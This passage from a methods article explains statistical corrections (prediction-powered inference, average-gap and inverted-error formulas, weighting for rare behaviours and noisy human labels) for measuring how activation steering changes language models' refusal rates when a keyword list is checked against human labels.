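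This average-gap correction is the simplest case of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. They trace it to survey sampling, where statisticians call it the difference estimator. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents a closely related method, design-based supervised learning, for social scientists who label documents with language models. In one of its simulations, labels that were 90 percent accurate still biased a regression so much that its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

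Both methods are valid no matter how poor the automatic labels are, as long as the human labels are correct and the researcher controls how texts are chosen for labelling. A poor word list makes the result less precise but does not bias it.

### How precise the corrected difference is

Suppose the list scores 2,000 completions per condition, and people label a separate 200 per condition. The corrected rate then has two sources of random error, the list's rate in the large sample and the average gap in the small one. For a yes-or-no score, the variance is

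variance = q(1 − q)/2,000 + [share of texts the list gets wrong − (average gap)²]/200

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give an equivalent formula. The share of texts the list gets wrong follows from its error rates:

unsteered: 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095

steered: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275

The variances are therefore

unsteered: 0.275 × 0.725/2,000 + (0.095 − 0.025²)/200 = 0.00010 + 0.00047 = 0.00057

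steered: 0.275 × 0.725/2,000 + (0.275 − 0.225²)/200 = 0.00010 + 0.00112 = 0.00122

The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the variances, √0.00179, or about 4.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 8.3 points, so the 95 percent interval for the effect runs from about 12 to 28 points. Without the correction, the estimated effect would be zero, with an interval from −3 to 3 points.

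The labelled samples alone would also have given 30 and 50 percent (60 and 100 refusals out of 200), so it is fair to ask what the word count adds. It helps when the labelled sample happens to be unusual. If the list had flagged 30 percent of the 2,000 unsteered texts but still 27.5 percent of the labelled ones, the corrected rate would be 32.5 percent, because the labelled sample probably contained too few refusals. How much this improves precision depends on the method:

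| Method | Standard error, unsteered | Standard error, steered | 95% interval for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.2 points | 3.5 points | 10.6 to 29.4 |
| Inverted error formula | 3.0 points | 6.5 points | 6.1 to 33.9 |
| Average gap | 2.4 points | 3.5 points | 11.7 to 28.3 |
| Average gap, best weight | 2.2 points | 3.1 points | 12.5 to 27.5 |

The inverted formula does worse than using the hand labels alone. It divides by recall + specificity − 1, which is only 0.45 for the steered text, so it more than doubles every random error. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that with large samples the average-gap correction always has a smaller variance than the inverted formula. Lee and colleagues compared the inverted formula with human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The human labels alone were more precise for all seven model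 judges they tested, although the gap was smaller for stronger judges.

The plain average-gap correction barely improves on the labels for the steered text. If recall there had been 45 percent instead of 50, it would have been slightly worse. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the word count a weight λ:

corrected rate = share of labelled texts with the behavior + λ × (list's rate over all texts − list's rate in the labelled sample)

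Setting λ = 0 uses the labels alone, and setting λ = 1 gives the plain correction. The best weights in the example are about 0.72 for the unsteered text and 0.51 for the steered text. A researcher can estimate these weights from the labelled sample, so a bad word list automatically gets little weight.

### How many texts to label

The word list saves more labelling work when its scores correlate more strongly with the human labels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that if the list scores far more texts than people label, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction equal to the square of that correlation. Here the squared correlation is 0.59 for the unsteered text and 0.25 for the steered text.

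The researcher would need about 91 labels per condition without the word count, and about 54 with it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 20-point effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. These sample sizes depend on recall, specificity and the true rate, which the researcher doesn't know beforehand but can estimate roughly from a small pilot sample. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

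The researcher can often reduce the number of labels needed further by labelling steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts. Some prompts lead to refusals in both conditions, and taking the difference within each prompt removes that variation. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compare translation systems this way and find that pairing is generally more efficient. The benefit of the phrase list then depends on how well changes in its score correlate with changes in the human label across prompts. A list that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts well may still predict these changes poorly.

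All of these calculations treat the texts as independent. If each prompt has several completions, the researcher should instead calculate the standard error from differences between prompts.

### When the human labels are wrong

Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out what happens when they are not. If labellers recognize a share s of the true cases and wrongly label a share f of the others as cases, then the rate they report is

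r = s × π + f × (1 − π)

Suppose the true refusal rate is 30 percent without steering and 50 percent with it, and labellers recognize 90 percent of refusals but mislabel 5 percent of non-refusals as refusals. They would report rates of 30.5 and 47.5 percent, so the corrected effect would be 17 points instead of 20, however many texts they labelled. If they knew which texts were steered and, expecting refusals there, mislabelled 15 percent of the steered non-refusals, the reported steered rate would rise to 52.5 percent and the effect to 22 points. Blinding the labellers helps to prevent errors caused by such expectations, but not the errors they make under both conditions.

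Wrong labels also distort the list's measured accuracy. Suppose the same blinded labellers check a perfect list. If the true refusal rate is 10 percent, they mark 13.5 percent of the texts as refusals, and the list flags only 9 of those 13.5 percentage points, so its recall appears to be 67 percent. At a true rate of 50 percent, its recall appears to be 95 percent. The researcher would conclude that steering had improved the list's recall, although the list made no errors in either condition.

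*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* finds the same dependence on the true rate when unreliable experts provide the reference labels. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, measured accuracy also tends to be too high when the labels and the automatic scores are strongly prone to the same mistakes. For example, labellers who overlook the soft refusals that a phrase list misses would make the list look more accurate than it is. *In Validations We Trust?* (2020) used large simulations of content analysis to show that poor human labels substantially increase the risk of a wrong conclusion about an automatic method.

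Taking a majority vote among labellers doesn't necessarily help, because several of them may find the same texts confusing. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested this with simulated data and with about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had rated for personal attacks. For the comments, they estimated how strongly attacks were related to whether the writer was logged in. Correcting a classifier with the majority label gave a coefficient that was off by 0.33 from the target of −1.42, and none of the 95 percent intervals in 200 repetitions contained the target.

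Their solution is to have an expert settle the label for a random part of the sample. Reviewing about a quarter of the labelled comments removed nearly all of the bias. The expert can concentrate on texts where the labellers disagreed, but must also see some where they agreed, since they may have agreed on the wrong label. In this test, the combined judgment of a separate group of crowdworkers served as the correct labels. The method therefore shows what a chosen labelling standard would have produced, but not whether that standard captures the behavior in the claim.

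The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* warns against rechecking only the labels that disagree with the word list. This can remove labelling errors that made the list look less accurate, but it misses every text that both the labellers and the list got wrong. The list's measured accuracy then rises even if its scores stay the same.

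### Rare behaviors

If a behavior occurs in 1 percent of texts, a random sample of 200 will contain about two examples, which is too few to estimate recall. The researcher can label more of the texts that are likely to show the behavior, but then has to account for the uneven sampling.

Suppose 40 of 2,000 completions contain a word from a list of threats. The researcher labels all 40 and finds 30 real threats, then labels 160 of the 1,960 texts without hits and finds four more. Each text without a hit had a 160/1,960 chance of selection, so each of those four threats represents 12.25 texts:

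30 + 4 × 12.25 = 79 threats, or about 4 percent of the completions

Without these weights, the estimated rate would be 17 percent (34/200), and estimated recall would be 88 percent (30/34) instead of the weighted 38 percent (30/79).

Doctors face the same problem when they send mainly patients with suspicious scans for a biopsy. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 75 of 100 patients with abnormal scans have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 have cancer. Only 40 of 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, and five of those 40 have cancer. Counting only the patients who had biopsies gives a recall of 91 percent and a specificity of 58 percent. Weighting them to represent all 500 patients changes the recall to 57 percent and the specificity to 91 percent.

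As that paper's title suggests, such corrections work poorly when the sample contains few missed cases. If the researcher had found three threats without hits instead of four, the estimated total would have been 67, and with five it would have been 91. Even if the researcher had found none, the texts without hits could still contain up to about 36 threats (an upper limit of 1.9 percent at 95 percent confidence), more than the 30 that the list caught.

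Labelling more texts makes the estimate more precise, and so does choosing them better. In the method of Egami and colleagues, the chance of selecting a text can depend on anything the researcher knows about it, as long as that chance is known and never zero. The researcher could use a model judge to flag possible threats among the texts without hits, then hand-label a larger share of the flagged texts. The judge doesn't have to be accurate, because the estimate is calculated from the human labels and the weights.

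### Using a correction at another steering strength

Labelling samples at every steering strength takes a lot of work, so a researcher may want to estimate the list's errors once and apply the correction at every strength. The inverted formula then requires only that recall and specificity stay the same, whereas the average-gap correction requires the gap to stay the same, which is less likely because the gap usually changes with the true rate. For this reason, Lee and colleagues recommend the inverted formula when only the true rate differs between the labelled texts and the rest.

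Here are the results of correcting the steered text with error rates from the unsteered text, when the true rate is 50 percent:

| Recall on steered text | List's rate | Inverted formula | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still 80% | 42.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Falls to 50% | 27.5% | 30% | 30% |

If recall falls, both corrections give the unsteered rate, so the effect disappears again. The phrase list that Khan and colleagues checked lost so much accuracy at high steering strengths that a correction estimated at low strengths would not have been safe to use there.

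A shared correction can reverse the direction of an effect. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions, with a third model as the judge. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but the inverted formula, with the same error rates for both, made it appear 33 points less accurate (interval −49 to −19). The judge was much worse at grading the first model's answers, with a recall + specificity − 1 of 0.09, against 0.38 for the second model's. Estimating a weighted average-gap correction separately for each model restored the right direction but overstated the difference at 14.9 points (interval 5.9 to 23.7).

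Testing whether accuracy has changed is not a reliable safeguard. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no statistically significant difference in how accurately the judge graded two models that performed almost equally well. Applying the same correction to both models still produced a significant difference of 8.9 points between them. A steering study that finds no significant change in recall between two strengths could make the same mistake, particularly if it labelled few texts.

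A researcher who can't label samples at eight steering strengths can choose three in advance, such as no steering, the main strength and the highest one. The corrected rates support claims about behavior at those three strengths. For the other five, the researcher can still plot the uncorrected counts, marked as word counts.
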